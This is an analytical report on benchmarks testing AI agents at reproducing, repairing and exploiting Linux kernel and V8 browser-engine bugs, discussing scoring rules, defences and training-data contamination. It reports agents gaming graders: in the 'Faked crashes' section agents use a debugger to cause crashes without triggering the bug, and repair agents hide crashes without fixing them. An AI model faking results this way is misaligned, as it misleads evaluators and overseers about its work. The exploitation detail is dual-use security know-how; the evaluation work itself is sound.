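Wang and colleagues write that a new kernel version or a changed option can alter a kernel's behaviour so much that the attacker needs a different strategy for each build. In one KEX-bench task, for instance, the agent's plan depended on two kinds of object coming from the same pool of memory, which happened because a kernel option was off. With the option on, the objects would have come from separate pools and the plan would have failed.

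Even a program that only crashes the kernel may stop working on another version, and *ReproShift* (2026) is devoted to adapting such reproducers. *kAgent* found that recent versions of the testing tool Syzkaller didn't work properly with the latest Linux kernel and caused unrelated crashes after the original bug was gone. A grader that looked only for a crash would have marked a correct repair as a failure.

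V8 doesn't share its heap with other programs, but its JIT compiler makes some bugs depend on timing. A compiler bug can't appear until a function has run often enough for the engine to compile it. Lee and Brumley add that the compiler optimizes code in several passes, and the order of the passes can determine whether an input reaches the bug. V8 also periodically removes objects that a program no longer uses, and Lee and colleagues note that some bugs appear only if this happens at the right moment.

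A JIT bug may also make the compiler produce wrong machine code without causing a crash or an error report from the sanitizer. Lee and Brumley found that this is why JIT bugs rarely caused crashes. An agent can therefore have the right idea and get no sign that it is right.

A kernel crash often destroys much of the evidence an agent would need to diagnose it, whereas a V8 crash leaves the agent with a working computer on which to run a debugger.

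Builders have found some ways around this. In KEX-bench's Linux memory tasks, a small addition to the kernel reports the state of the monitored memory even as the kernel crashes. On Windows, the second virtual machine can examine the first after a crash. Pu and colleagues let their agent pause the kernel with a debugger and block its other access to the machine during the pause, so that the agent doesn't mistake a paused kernel for a frozen one.

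It is less clear how much the agents benefit from a debugger. When Pu and colleagues removed it, the success rate fell by one percentage point with the stronger of their two models and didn't change with the other. But their tasks ended at a crash, which leaves a message in the kernel's log. An agent trying to work out why an exploit narrowly failed may need the debugger more.

### Clean starts

Giving every attempt a fresh machine avoids leftover damage. Jang and colleagues start a new virtual machine for each Linux attempt, with a temporary layer over its files so that any changes disappear afterwards. For Windows, they restore the disk from a saved copy. Wang and colleagues start a virtual machine for each connection and let the agent reset the target at any time.

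Pu and colleagues use snapshots that include the machine's memory, so every run starts with the same objects in the same places, which removes some of the noise from the heap. This is a good choice for a test that requires only a crash, but it could make an exploitation test too easy. A snapshot taken after boot also preserves the kernel's location, which KASLR randomizes at boot. An agent could find a kernel address once, hardcode it, and succeed after every restart with an exploit that would fail on any other machine.

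Exploitation benchmarks therefore need some randomness. KEX-bench sets new secret values for its memory tasks at every boot, and its grader rejected a program made for an earlier boot in all six trials. Lee and Brumley similarly rearrange V8's memory between rounds of grading.

Fresh machines and snapshots do not control timing, which also depends on the server's speed and what else it is running. Wang and colleagues gave each agent four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, but ran their experiments on three kinds of server. This variation is unlikely to matter for most tasks, but it might for a race condition with a very short window.

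### How the counting rule changes a score

Some exploits will always be unreliable, so a benchmark needs a rule for scoring them. Suppose an agent writes an exploit that works 60% of the time, and the grader runs it three times. If all three runs must succeed, the chance of credit is 0.6³, or 21.6%. If one success is enough, the exploit fails only when all three runs fail, so the chance of credit is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%.

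| Chance that one run succeeds | Credit if all three must succeed | Credit if one success is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 93.6% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 99.99% |

These figures assume that the runs are independent. If a shared factor, such as a slow server, decides the outcome of all three, the two rules give more similar results.

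An exploit that works 80% of the time, the minimum v8CTF asked for, would fail the strict rule almost half the time. The lenient rule has the opposite fault, since an exploit that works on only one try in ten would pass it more than a quarter of the time.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. If one model writes 10 exploits that each work 95% of the time and another writes 20 that each work 60% of the time, the first gets credit for 8.6 exploits on average under the strict rule and the second for 4.3. Under the lenient rule, they get credit for 10 and 18.7.

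Real benchmarks mix the two rules. In ExploitGym, the agent has two hours, can reset the target, and needs to capture the flag only once, so an unreliable exploit has many chances. ExploitBench credits a submission only if it succeeds in all three rounds, but the agent can submit as often as it likes within its 300 turns and keeps any credit it earns. An exploit that works 60% of the time has a 21.6% chance of passing on its first submission but about a 91% chance of passing at least once in ten, so the three-round rule is strict only for an agent that stops submitting early.

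The same arithmetic affects the checks that builders run on their own tasks. Lee and colleagues run each PoC several times on the vulnerable build and accept the bug if at least one run gives the expected crash. On the fixed build, no run may give that crash. This is sensible but less reliable for rare crashes. If a PoC works one time in ten and the fix does nothing, there is still a 59% chance that five runs on the "fixed" build will all pass.

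The same exploit can succeed or fail by chance, and a model may also pursue different ideas each time it starts the same task. Pu and colleagues ran the same model twice on their 100 bugs, and it reproduced 56 the first time and 52 the second. It reproduced eleven bugs only in the first run and seven only in the second, for a total of 63 different bugs across both runs. Retrying the bugs that failed both times brought the total to 64. One could fairly report this model's score as 52%, 56% or 64%, and a four-point gap between two different models would be very weak evidence that one is better.

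The spread was wider in KEX-bench. Jang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 five times on every task, with a PoC supplied. It solved 8 to 13 of the 25 Linux tasks in each run, an average of 41%, but solved 21 (84%) at least once. On Windows, it averaged 24% per run and solved 7 of the 20 tasks (35%) at least once.

If every task had been equally hard, five runs at these averages would have solved about 23 Linux tasks and 15 Windows tasks at least once. The Linux result is close to this, so which tasks the model solved in a given run depended a lot on luck. On Windows, it solved the same few tasks repeatedly and never solved the other 13, so more attempts would probably raise its score only slowly.

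ExploitBench reports the best result from three runs on each bug. On the bugs where the strongest model managed to run its own code, it typically did so in two of the three runs, so a single run would have given it a lower score. ExploitGym's main results come from one run per task. Some of the gap between the two benchmarks' V8 scores could therefore come from the number of runs, in addition to the differences in defences and information.

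The best scoring rule depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A failed kernel exploit may crash the machine and alert its owner, so an attacker with a single target needs an exploit that works the first time, while an attacker with thousands of targets can tolerate one that usually fails. One success is probably enough to show that a model can write a working exploit at all, but the result means little without the number of tries. An exploit that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing if the agent gets a hundred tries.

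## Defences, chains of bugs and the problem of unknown exploitability

Even when a bug is repeatable, the task builder has to decide what counts as exploiting it. "Exploit this browser" could mean taking control of part of the JavaScript engine's memory or taking over the whole computer from a web page. To get from the first to the second, an attacker has to get past several barriers and may need another bug for each one.

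### From a web page to the whole computer

An attack on Chrome that starts in V8 typically has to get through the heap sandbox and then the renderer sandbox. From the renderer, the attacker can attack the browser process or the operating system's kernel directly. The attacker can also go through the GPU process first, because it handles graphics and has more rights than the renderer, though still not many. Gaining administrator rights may take another bug.

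An agent that succeeds half the time at each of four stages will complete the whole chain about 6% of the time, if the stages are independent. A test that rewards only the full chain would barely distinguish this agent from one that fails at every stage, which is a good reason to test the stages separately.

Multiplying the scores from separate tests does not give the chance of a full attack, because each test starts from different conditions. A kernel task usually starts from an ordinary user account. An attacker who has just taken over a renderer has far fewer rights, and the renderer sandbox may block the system calls that the kernel exploit needs.

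Builders also have to decide what counts as getting past a defence. Chromium's developers assume that an attacker can already read memory outside the heap sandbox, and they aim to stop the attacker from changing it. Lee and Brumley count reading that memory as a capability beyond the sandbox. An agent that can read the memory but not write to it has therefore got past the sandbox on Lee and Brumley's scale, but not by the developers' definition.

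### Calif's chain of five bugs

*Journey to Root, Episode I*, published by the security company Calif in July 2026, describes an attack on Chrome for Windows that needed five vulnerabilities to get as far as the GPU process. Three people worked on it part-time with Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Control of memory inside the heap sandbox | 1, in a JIT compiler |
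| Out of the heap sandbox, to code running in the renderer | 2, one of which only leaked information |
| From the renderer into the GPU process | 2, one of which only leaked information |

The team found its first bug in March 2026 and had a reliable exploit about three months later, in early June. The work earned the team $117,000 in rewards from Google. Calif estimates that a top security firm would previously have spent six months to a year on the same job, working almost full-time. That estimate is a guess, because nobody ran the project without AI for comparison. But the researcher who found the bugs had almost no experience with browsers, which makes a large speed-up plausible.

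The chain is weak evidence of what a model could do alone, because people chose which information to give the models, argued with them about candidate bugs and checked the results. The models did much of the slow work of making the exploit reliable.

Such a chain would be hard to turn into a benchmark task. ExploitGym gives an agent two hours, and even a much faster agent might not fit three months of part-time work into that. The builder would also need one version of Chrome that contains all five bugs, which means a version released before any of them was fixed. On March 12, Google fixed a graphics bug that seems to be part of the chain, nearly four weeks before the team discovered two of the V8 bugs.

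Demonstrations of part of a chain are also easy to misread. Calif's first instalment covers only the renderer, so its demonstration runs Chrome with the renderer sandbox switched off, and the exploit opens Notepad. Calif explains this, but someone who saw only the Notepad window could think the exploit had escaped Chrome's sandbox.

### What a task on the V8 shell leaves out

ExploitGym and ExploitBench both test V8 through d8, a command-line program that runs JavaScript without the rest of the browser. V8's developers use d8 for testing, so it includes functions that read files and run commands. Wang and colleagues removed these functions because an agent could have used them to read the flag without exploiting anything.

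A d8 task measures whether an agent can use a V8 bug to run its own code in the process that contains V8. This is a large part of a browser attack and requires the same knowledge of the engine. But d8 has no renderer sandbox, so an agent that gets this far in ExploitGym can start a helper program that reads the flag, while in Chrome it would still be confined to a process with almost no privileges.

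Even the V8 part may not work in the browser. When Calif's team left Claude to port the exploit from d8 to Chrome, one step failed because it relied on a testing function that web pages can't use. Claude tried many strategies without finding a replacement, then solved the problem immediately after a hint of a few words. This is only one case, but an agent that had passed a d8 test with that exploit would have failed on the real browser without the hint.

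Lee and Brumley describe their set-up as the configuration that real attackers face. That is true of V8, which has its normal defences on, but not of Chrome as a whole. They also warn against reading their scores as a rate of successful attacks. A real attacker needs a useful payload, has to avoid security software and may not know which version the victim is running.

### What a local kernel task leaves out

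A Linux task typically gives the agent an ordinary account and checks whether it can gain the kernel's privileges. It doesn't test how the attacker got onto the machine, which might have been through a stolen password or a bug in a web server. This is realistic for a shared server, where anyone with an account can attack the kernel, but less realistic for a laptop whose owner visits a malicious page.

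The agent's exact rights also matter a lot. Wang and colleagues run the agent's program inside its own sandbox. They keep the flag on a disk that the program can't open even if it becomes the administrator of a user namespace, since that role doesn't give it real control of the machine. Under an older version of Google's kernelCTF rules, an exploit for the kernels used in Google's cloud earned $21,000, but only $10,500 if it relied on user namespaces or on io_uring, an optional Linux feature for fast input and output.

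### Defences off, on or switchable

Switching defences off makes it easier to see whether an agent can gain control from a particular bug, because the agent doesn't have to defeat protections unrelated to that bug. It also makes bugs from different years easier to compare, since defences changed over that time. Finally, it produces more successes. If every model scores zero, the benchmark can't show which is better or whether any is improving.

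Lee and Brumley object that switching off defences such as the heap sandbox changes "the capability being measured". The objection seems right for the heap sandbox, because an attacker who corrupts one V8 object may be able to reach the rest of the process directly when the sandbox is off, but needs a different plan when it is on. The objection is weaker for ASLR, because an attacker can often keep the same plan and add a step to find the missing addresses.

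Leaving the defences on shows the danger to real users more accurately, but it adds a second task, because an agent given one V8 bug must also find its own way out of the heap sandbox. Some agents in ExploitGym did this through weaknesses that were already public. Google may since have fixed those, so a success against a two-year-old V8 is weaker evidence about today's Chrome. Scores of zero are also more likely with the defences on, although Lee and Brumley reduce this problem by crediting intermediate steps.

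ExploitGym lets a builder run the same bug with defences on or off. Its switches control ASLR and the heap sandbox for V8, and KASLR and user namespaces for Linux. This design is the most informative, but it is expensive. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, or roughly $31,000 for one pass through all 898 tasks, so they turned the defences on only for tasks that an agent had already solved with them off.

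Rerunning only the tasks an agent solved with defences off can make the defences look better than they are. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and a defence makes no difference. The agent solves about 50 tasks with the defence off. When those 50 are rerun with the defence on, it solves about 25, so the defence appears to have stopped half the exploits. Most exploits in ExploitGym did fail once the defences were on, and chance probably explains only part of that. Running every task several times in both settings would show how many of the failures were due to chance.

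Results with the defences on deserve more weight in judging the present danger to users. Results with them off are more useful as an early warning, because an agent that can already exploit the bug may need only one more skill to get past the defences.

### Tasks that may be impossible

Many of the bugs that syzbot and ClusterFuzz find have no known exploit, so when an agent fails to exploit one, the agent may be too weak or the task may be impossible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had concluded that the bug couldn't be exploited. Stopping is correct when the task is impossible, but it scores zero, the same as giving up on a solvable task.

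Builders can't easily remove the impossible tasks, because a crash report often doesn't show what an attacker could do with the bug. *SyzScope* (2021) used fuzzing and program analysis to look for worse effects of more than a thousand syzbot bugs that seemed low-risk, and found that 183 of them could have high-risk effects. The tool may have missed such effects in the others.

Experts also misjudge how exploitable bugs are. Lee and Brumley report cases in which experienced researchers expected much less from a bug than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview achieved with it. In one case, the model carried out a plan that Lee and another exploit author had privately rejected as too complex to work reliably. Only a success can settle whether a task is possible, because no number of failed attempts proves that it is impossible.

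Suppose an agent solves 20 of 100 tasks. What this says about its skill depends on how many of the tasks are possible.

| Impossible tasks | Possible tasks | Tasks solved | Success on possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 75 | 25 | 20 | 80% |

Suppose an agent solves 20 of 100 tasks. If all 100 are possible, the agent is fairly weak and later models could score five times as high. If 75 are impossible, the agent is already close to the maximum possible score of 25. Later models could then improve a great deal but gain only five points, and people might wrongly conclude that progress had stalled.

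It is unknown how many of ExploitGym's 898 tasks are possible. With the defences off and a two-hour limit per task, Mythos Preview solved 157. All the models' runs together, including some with a six-hour limit, solved 239, so at least that many are possible. Mythos Preview's success rate on possible tasks is therefore between 17% (if all 898 are possible) and 66% (if only those 239 are).

This problem mostly doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same tasks, because every model scores zero on an impossible task. It does affect comparisons between targets, because the share of tasks that are possible can differ. For example, if 80 of 100 V8 tasks and 20 of 100 kernel tasks are possible, an agent that solves 20 V8 tasks and 10 kernel tasks has solved 25% of the possible V8 tasks and 50% of the possible kernel tasks. Its raw scores of 20% and 10% would still make V8 look easier.

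Switching on a defence can also make a task impossible. If an ordinary program can reach a kernel bug only through user namespaces, then switching them off puts the bug out of reach of even the most skilled attacker. If an agent's score falls from 20 solved tasks to five, it might be because only five are still possible and the agent solves them all. Or all 20 might still be possible, but the agent can't get past the defence in the other 15. In the first case, the defence would stop a more capable agent too, while in the second, the next model may get past it.

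The raw score is the right one for some purposes. A maintainer with a hundred new fuzzer reports wants to know how many of them an agent could turn into attacks, so the total should include the bugs that can't be exploited.

### Known exploits and training data

kernelCTF bugs largely avoid the problem of impossible tasks, because somebody has already captured a flag with each of them. The guarantee covers only the conditions of the original exploit, though. If that exploit needed user namespaces and the benchmark switches them off, nobody knows whether the task is still possible.

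Tasks with this guarantee risk contamination, because the published solutions may be in a model's training data. Wang and colleagues block internet access during tests, except for a short list of software download sites, but this can't remove what a model learned in training. They consider it an advantage that their other tasks have few published solutions. A task builder therefore has to choose between bugs that may be impossible to exploit and bugs whose solutions the model may have already seen.

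Pu and colleagues tried to measure whether familiarity with a bug helped models reproduce it, using their 100 kernelCTF bugs. Their stronger model reproduced 34 of the 58 bugs with patches from before its training cutoff (59%) and 22 of the 42 with later patches (52%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a large effect, since the figures are compatible with a reproduction rate for the older bugs anywhere from 14 points lower to 26 points higher. The agent also had to cause only a crash, and a published exploit probably helps more with the later steps of exploitation.

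The random values that graders use offer some protection against memorisation. Lee and Brumley's grader gave no credit to any of the 429 submissions that relied on fixed addresses. But an agent that remembers the strategy from a write-up can apply it to new values. Lee and Brumley saw agents use general techniques, apparently learned in training, much as a human researcher would, and they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

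The cleanest test would use bugs that somebody has exploited but that became public after the model's training cutoff. Few exist, and each new model with a later cutoff rules some of them out. Jang and colleagues found that only one of the 40 vulnerabilities in KEX-bench was newer than GPT-5.4's cutoff of August 2025. Only three were newer than the cutoff even for the models with the earliest known cutoffs, so they didn't calculate a separate success rate for newer bugs.

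## 2024 to early 2026: kernel tasks that stop at a crash

If a benchmark only requires an AI to fix or trigger kernel bugs, nobody needs to know whether those bugs are exploitable. The first large tests of language models on Linux were of this kind. In 2024 researchers began asking models to repair kernel crashes, and in February 2026 Pu and colleagues asked agents to cause them.

### Why repair came first

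Syzbot publishes nearly everything a repair task needs, including the crash report, the reproducer and the patch that the kernel's developers accepted. The reproducer also works as a grader, since anyone can apply a model's patch, run the reproducer again and see whether the kernel still crashes. An attack task also needs a goal beyond the crash and a way to check whether the model reached it, and syzbot provides neither.

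Repairs were also in high demand. According to *kAgent*, fuzzers had found thousands of kernel crashes, and developers couldn't fix them fast enough. The risk of helping attackers may have mattered too. Wang and colleagues call exploitation research dual-use because it helps defenders but also makes attacks easier, and a repair benchmark mostly avoids that problem.

### The first scores

*KGym* presents its test as similar to SWE-bench but harder. SWE-bench is a popular benchmark in which models fix reported problems in ordinary software. KGym's dataset, kBenchSyz, has 279 syzbot bugs that developers fixed between 2018 and 2023. Each bug's reproducer had to crash the kernel version in which syzbot found the bug and the version just before the fix, but not the fixed version. Models patch the version just before the fix, so researchers can compare the models' patches directly with the developers'.

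The kGym platform compiles the patched kernel on one cloud machine and runs the reproducer on another. The patch passes if the kernel runs for 10 minutes without crashing. One test takes 17 to 30 minutes, of which compiling the kernel takes 15 to 20. Ten machines could run about 720 tests a day.

In the first experiments, each model received a crash report and some source files in a single prompt. It wasn't acting as an agent and had to write a patch without testing it. In the assisted setting, the prompt contained the files the developers had changed. In the unassisted setting, a keyword search chose three of the kernel's roughly 50,000 files.

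GPT-4 Turbo had the highest scores. With ten patches per bug, it fixed 15 of the 279 bugs (5.38%) when it was given the faulty files and two (0.72%) when it wasn't. With one patch per bug, it fixed three when given the files and none otherwise. Claude 3 Sonnet was tested with only one patch per bug and fixed five when given the files, so it might have come first if the budget had allowed it ten.

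These scores partly reflect the set-up. The keyword search found all the necessary files for fewer than 3% of the bugs, so the unassisted test mostly tested the search. In the assisted setting, 51 bugs counted as failures because their files didn't fit in the prompt. Patches also had to follow a strict format with exact line numbers, and even with ten tries GPT-4 Turbo produced a usable patch for only 57% of the bugs. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* later let GPT-4o rewrite whole functions instead, and its score rose from 2.8% to 10.5%.

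The grader could also make the opposite error and pass a bad patch if an unreliable reproducer happened not to trigger the bug. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* found that about a third of its bugs had unreliable reproducers. It ran each reproducer on 26 virtual machines instead of one, and kGym's method then scored 1.4%. The paper attributes the whole fall from 5.38% to unreliable reproducers, but this is doubtful. The 1.4% is two bugs out of a different set of 143, and the 5.38% came from allowing ten patches per bug. With one patch, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 1.08% on kGym itself.

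### The live benchmark of 2026

By early 2026 the same kind of task looked much easier. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) introduced Live-kBench, a benchmark that adds new bugs as syzbot reports them. A program collects the reports every week, tries up to five times to reproduce each crash, and discards bugs that don't reliably crash the kernel. The first release has 534 bugs that syzbot reported between April 2024 and December 2025.

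Here the models do work as agents. They can search the whole kernel source, edit it and run a command that sends their changes to a remote machine. The machine returns one of three results: the crash is gone, the kernel still crashes, or the code doesn't compile. For the final grade, the reproducer runs 25 times on the patched kernel. An AI judge then votes nine times on whether the patch has the same structure and logic as the developers' fix. The judge's answer matched the human one on 71 of 79 patches that people had already compared by hand.

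| Test | Bugs | Model or system | Help | Crashes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KGym* | kBenchSyz | GPT-4 Turbo | The faulty files; ten patches | 5.4% |
| *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* | 143 memory bugs | GPT-5 Thinking | The change that introduced the bug | 43.4% |
| *kAgent* | kBenchSyz | kAgent | The faulty files; repeated testing | 65% |
| *kAgent* | kBenchSyz | kAgent | Repeated testing | 54.5% |
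| Huang and colleagues | 534 recent bugs | Claude Opus 4.5 | Repeated testing | 74.2% |

The rows use different bugs and different kinds of help, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from better models, but it does show that the low scores of 2024 were soon out of date. Money mattered less than expected. An early version of kAgent cost $21.62 per bug, according to *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, whereas GPT-5 Thinking wrote its patches for 18 cents each.

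### Stopping a crash without fixing the bug

Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of the crashes in Live-kBench, but only 20% of its patches both stopped the crash and matched the developers' fix. The share of correct repairs is probably between these figures, because a patch can be correct without matching the developers' fix, and it can stop the crash while breaking something else. Huang and colleagues describe patches that skip the faulty code or hide the error by replacing a bad value with a valid one.

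For example, one of GPT-4 Turbo's successes in *KGym* was a patch for a USB television receiver driver that leaked memory because it didn't free an object. The developers' fix frees the object when a set-up step fails. GPT-4 Turbo's patch, as printed, seems to free it even when the step succeeds and the driver still needs the object. This would stop the leak, and so pass the test, but it could introduce a use-after-free.

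Many patches that stop a crash are still wrong. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* examined 31 of GPT-4o's crash-stopping patches by hand and classed 14 as wrong. It also cites a similar check of the early kAgent, in which about half of 79 patches were wrong.

Letting agents test their patches made the problem more visible. When Gemini 3 Pro could run the patched kernel, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 58% to 75%, but the share of its patches that matched the developers' stayed at 15%. With the faulty files named, it stopped fewer crashes (69%) but matched slightly more often (17%). Huang and colleagues think this hint leads agents to repair more bugs rather than just suppress crashes. Agents tend to work towards whatever part of the grading they can check themselves, which here is only whether the kernel crashes.

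### Old bugs and new bugs

New bugs are added every week so that models can be tested on bugs that are not in their training data. Gemini 3 Pro's training data ends in January 2025, so Huang and colleagues compared its results on the 218 bugs that developers had fixed by then with its results on the 316 fixed later. On average, it stopped 78% of the older crashes and 73% of the newer ones. Its patches matched the developers' for 16.7% of the older bugs and 13.6% of the newer ones.

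The paper reports an advantage of "up to 25%" on older bugs, but this is a relative figure. It comes from counting a bug as matched if any of ten attempts matched, which gives 33.0% for older bugs and 26.3% for newer ones, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. If the cutoff made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 9% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern, but its training data ends in the same month, so the later bugs could instead be harder for both models. Memorisation probably helps a little, but these results are weak evidence for a large effect.

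The benchmark also has to keep adding tasks, because new models may have training cutoffs later than the existing ones. DAPLab's *Live Kernel Crash Resolution* (2026), a project page from a Columbia University lab, describes the tasks as coming from after the models' cutoff. That was true of only 316 of the first 534 tasks for Gemini 3 Pro, and it will be true of fewer for models with later cutoffs.

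### From a patch to a crash

*Patch-to-PoC*, by Pu and colleagues, reverses the repair task. Its system, K-Repro, receives a published fix and must crash a kernel that lacks it.

The only input is the identifier of the fix in Linux's public records. A script that uses no AI retrieves the patch and the developers' message about it, and sets up the unpatched kernel in a virtual machine. The agent can then look up functions in the source code, send C programs to the virtual machine, type commands there, restart it after a crash, and inspect its memory with a debugger. It has up to 10 hours to work, without internet access.

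A typical attempt starts with the patch. The agent reads the surrounding code, forms a theory about what goes wrong without the fix, and writes a program to test it. If the kernel doesn't crash, the agent reads the output and revises the program or the theory. In the stronger of the two settings, the agent wrote about seven versions of its program per bug, and only six successes came from a first version.

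Pu and colleagues used OpenAI models in both settings, on 100 kernelCTF bugs.

| | Stronger setting | Weaker setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, extra-high reasoning | GPT-5.1 Codex, medium reasoning |
| Bugs reproduced | 56% | 47% |
| Average cost per bug tried | $4.02 | $4.66 |
| Average time per bug tried | 19 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Slowest success | 34 minutes | 128 minutes |

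The stronger setting was also cheaper, mainly because it spent less time on bugs it couldn't reproduce. It cost about $7 per reproduced bug, including failures. Cutting the time limit from 10 hours to one would have kept all of the stronger setting's successes and all but two of the weaker one's. Repeated runs also levelled off at 64%, so more time or more attempts would probably not have helped much with the remaining bugs.

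K-Repro also did better than SyzDirect, a fuzzer from 2023 that steers its inputs towards the patched code. Pu and colleagues could set up 85 of the 100 older syzbot bugs from SyzDirect's own test, and K-Repro reproduced 57 of them. SyzDirect had reproduced 42 of the full 100, with ten attempts at each. K-Repro's successful reproductions took 17 minutes on average, compared with almost 12 hours for SyzDirect's.

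K-Repro may have benefited in that comparison from what the models remembered from training, because these bugs were public well before the training cutoff and syzbot publishes its reproducers. This is less of a concern for the kernelCTF result, since 42 of those 100 patches came after the cutoff.

### Which bugs the agents could trigger

| Kind of bug | Stronger setting | Weaker setting |
|---|---|---|
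| Race condition | 7 of 24 (29.2%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| No race condition | 49 of 76 (64.5%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Out-of-bounds, no race | 13 of 15 (87%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Use-after-free or double free, no race | 36 of 60 (60%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| Patch before the training cutoff | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 28 of 58 (48.3%) |
| Patch after the training cutoff | 22 of 42 (52.4%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) |

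The gap between race conditions and other bugs is too large to be due to chance. The debugger rarely helped the agents get the timing right. Researchers had exploited all 24 races, so the agents were still far behind the best people on this kind of bug.

Out-of-bounds bugs, where the kernel reads or writes past the edge of a block of memory, were the easiest. The agent mainly has to work out which sizes or positions would cause this. For a use-after-free or a double free (where the kernel frees the same memory twice), the agent has to follow an object's lifetime through different parts of the kernel. These bugs are more likely to involve races, but Pu and colleagues found them still significantly harder after accounting for this.

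The falls of six and three percentage points after the training cutoff aren't statistically significant, but they are similar to the five-point fall that Huang and colleagues found for Gemini 3 Pro's repairs. Both results are consistent with a small benefit from memorisation.

The developers' messages made a bigger difference. In 87 of the 100 fixes, the developers acknowledged that someone could trigger the bug, and in eight of those they explained how. When Pu and colleagues removed the messages and left only the code changes, the success rate fell from 56% to 39% in the stronger setting and from 47% to 36% in the weaker one. Vaguer messages would therefore slow attackers only a little, and they would also make it harder to decide which fixes to adopt first.

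Agents could usually get to the faulty code. In 29 failed runs in the stronger setting, the agent had set the debugger to pause the kernel at a chosen line, and the kernel reached that line in all 29. By contrast, ReachabilityAgent had one success in five, though on different targets.

The most common problem, a wrong theory about the bug, explained eight of the 13 persistent failures that Pu and colleagues studied. In one, the patch and its message both referred to one kind of object, and the agents tried to make the kernel misuse that object. The real error affected a related object that appeared in neither. In another case, outside those 13, the bug appears only if the kernel uses a particular method to run its encryption code. In one run, the agent noticed this because it read the encryption code itself, while agents in the other runs looked mainly at the code's interface definitions.

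### Faked crashes

K-Repro's grading script accepts any kernel crash in the virtual machine's log. Pu and colleagues chose this rule because one kernel bug can cause several different crashes, so a script can't easily tell whether a crash came from the right bug.

In four cases the agent used the debugger to cause a crash, by changing the kernel's memory or calling kernel functions directly. A grader that read only the log would have given the agent credit for the crash, even though its program hadn't triggered the vulnerability. Pu and colleagues classed these cases as cheating, counted them as failures and added rules to the script to catch similar ones. The agent may not have meant to deceive anyone, since changing memory by hand is also a way to test a theory about a bug.

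They also reviewed the logs and actions from the successful runs in the stronger setting and confirmed that the crashes happened at the right place, so the 56% is more trustworthy than the grading rule alone would suggest. For most of the other runs, including those without developers' messages, they relied on the script and its new rules. A more reliable grader would run the finished program on a fresh virtual machine with no debugger attached, and then on a patched kernel, which should not crash. CyberGym already ran this patched-version check for ordinary programs.

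### How far a crash is from an exploit

A crash on a kernelCTF bug is a step towards an attack, because researchers have already exploited all of these bugs. It also shows that the agent understands something about the flaw and can trigger it. K-Repro often produced a crash in under 20 minutes for a few dollars, while a Linux fix can take weeks or months to reach users. An attacker with the same tools would still have to write the rest of the exploit, but would have most of those weeks or months to do it.

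A crash means less for syzbot bugs because, as Pu and colleagues note, syzbot tests the whole kernel, including parts that ordinary users can't reach. If only an administrator can trigger a bug, an attacker can't use it to gain administrator access.

KASAN also makes a crash easier to trigger, because it catches bad memory accesses that wouldn't crash an ordinary kernel. A read one byte past the end of an object earns the same credit as a write that could give an attacker full control of the machine. The agent doesn't have to carry out any of the later steps of an exploit.

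Repair scores are even less direct evidence of exploitation ability, since the model starts with a working reproducer and tries to stop it from crashing the kernel. A model that stops 74% of crashes has shown that it can navigate the kernel's code and change the kernel's behavior. It may not have understood the bug, since many of the patches hide it without fixing it.

Models in early 2026 seemed to have uneven skills. Anthropic wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". A month later it quoted this sentence to show how quickly this had changed with its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. Neither kGym nor K-Repro could have detected the change, because both stop at the crash. ExploitGym starts from the crash, and KEX-bench later measured the gap between crashing a kernel and controlling it.

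## May 2026: ExploitGym tests user programs, V8 and the Linux kernel side by side

In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues give an agent a proof of concept that triggers a crash through a known bug, and two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. The benchmark has 898 tasks, of which 520 target user programs, 185 target V8 and 193 target the Linux kernel. All tasks have the same time limit and require the same kind of proof of success, so researchers could finally compare how well the same models exploit ordinary software, a browser engine and a kernel.

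### The tasks

The user programs come from 161 open-source projects, including FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Many of the bugs are from CyberGym. Others are from OSV, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, and people found them without fuzzing, for example by reading the code. These bugs had no PoCs, so Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write them and checked each one by hand. Using Claude could tilt the set slightly towards bugs that Claude models understand. The benchmark leaves out programs that run scripts with access to files, because one ordinary line of script would count as an exploit.

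The agent works in one container and attacks a target that runs separately. It can examine its own copy of the vulnerable software before attacking the target. In both the user-program and V8 tasks, the flag is protected by a helper program that the agent can start only by taking control of the vulnerable program. In the kernel tasks, the flag is on the protected disk described earlier.

In one of its successes, GPT-5.4 started with the five-line V8 PoC mentioned earlier, which does no damage in the release build. It worked out the bug's underlying cause and wrote a different input that made V8 read past the end of an object. It then extended this until it could read memory anywhere in the process, found the addresses it needed and started the helper. The newsletter writer kenhuangus puts the whole run at 71 minutes. ClusterFuzz had reported the bug in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training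 cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have memorised a solution. GPT-5.4 failed when Wang and colleagues switched the defences on.

### Results with the defences off

The table shows how many tasks each model solved using the assigned bug, with the share of that target's tasks in brackets.

| Model | User programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All tasks (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (20.6%) | 38 (20.5%) | 12 (6.2%) | 157 (17.5%) |
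| GPT-5.5 | 71 (13.7%) | 27 (14.6%) | 22 (11.4%) | 120 (13.4%) |
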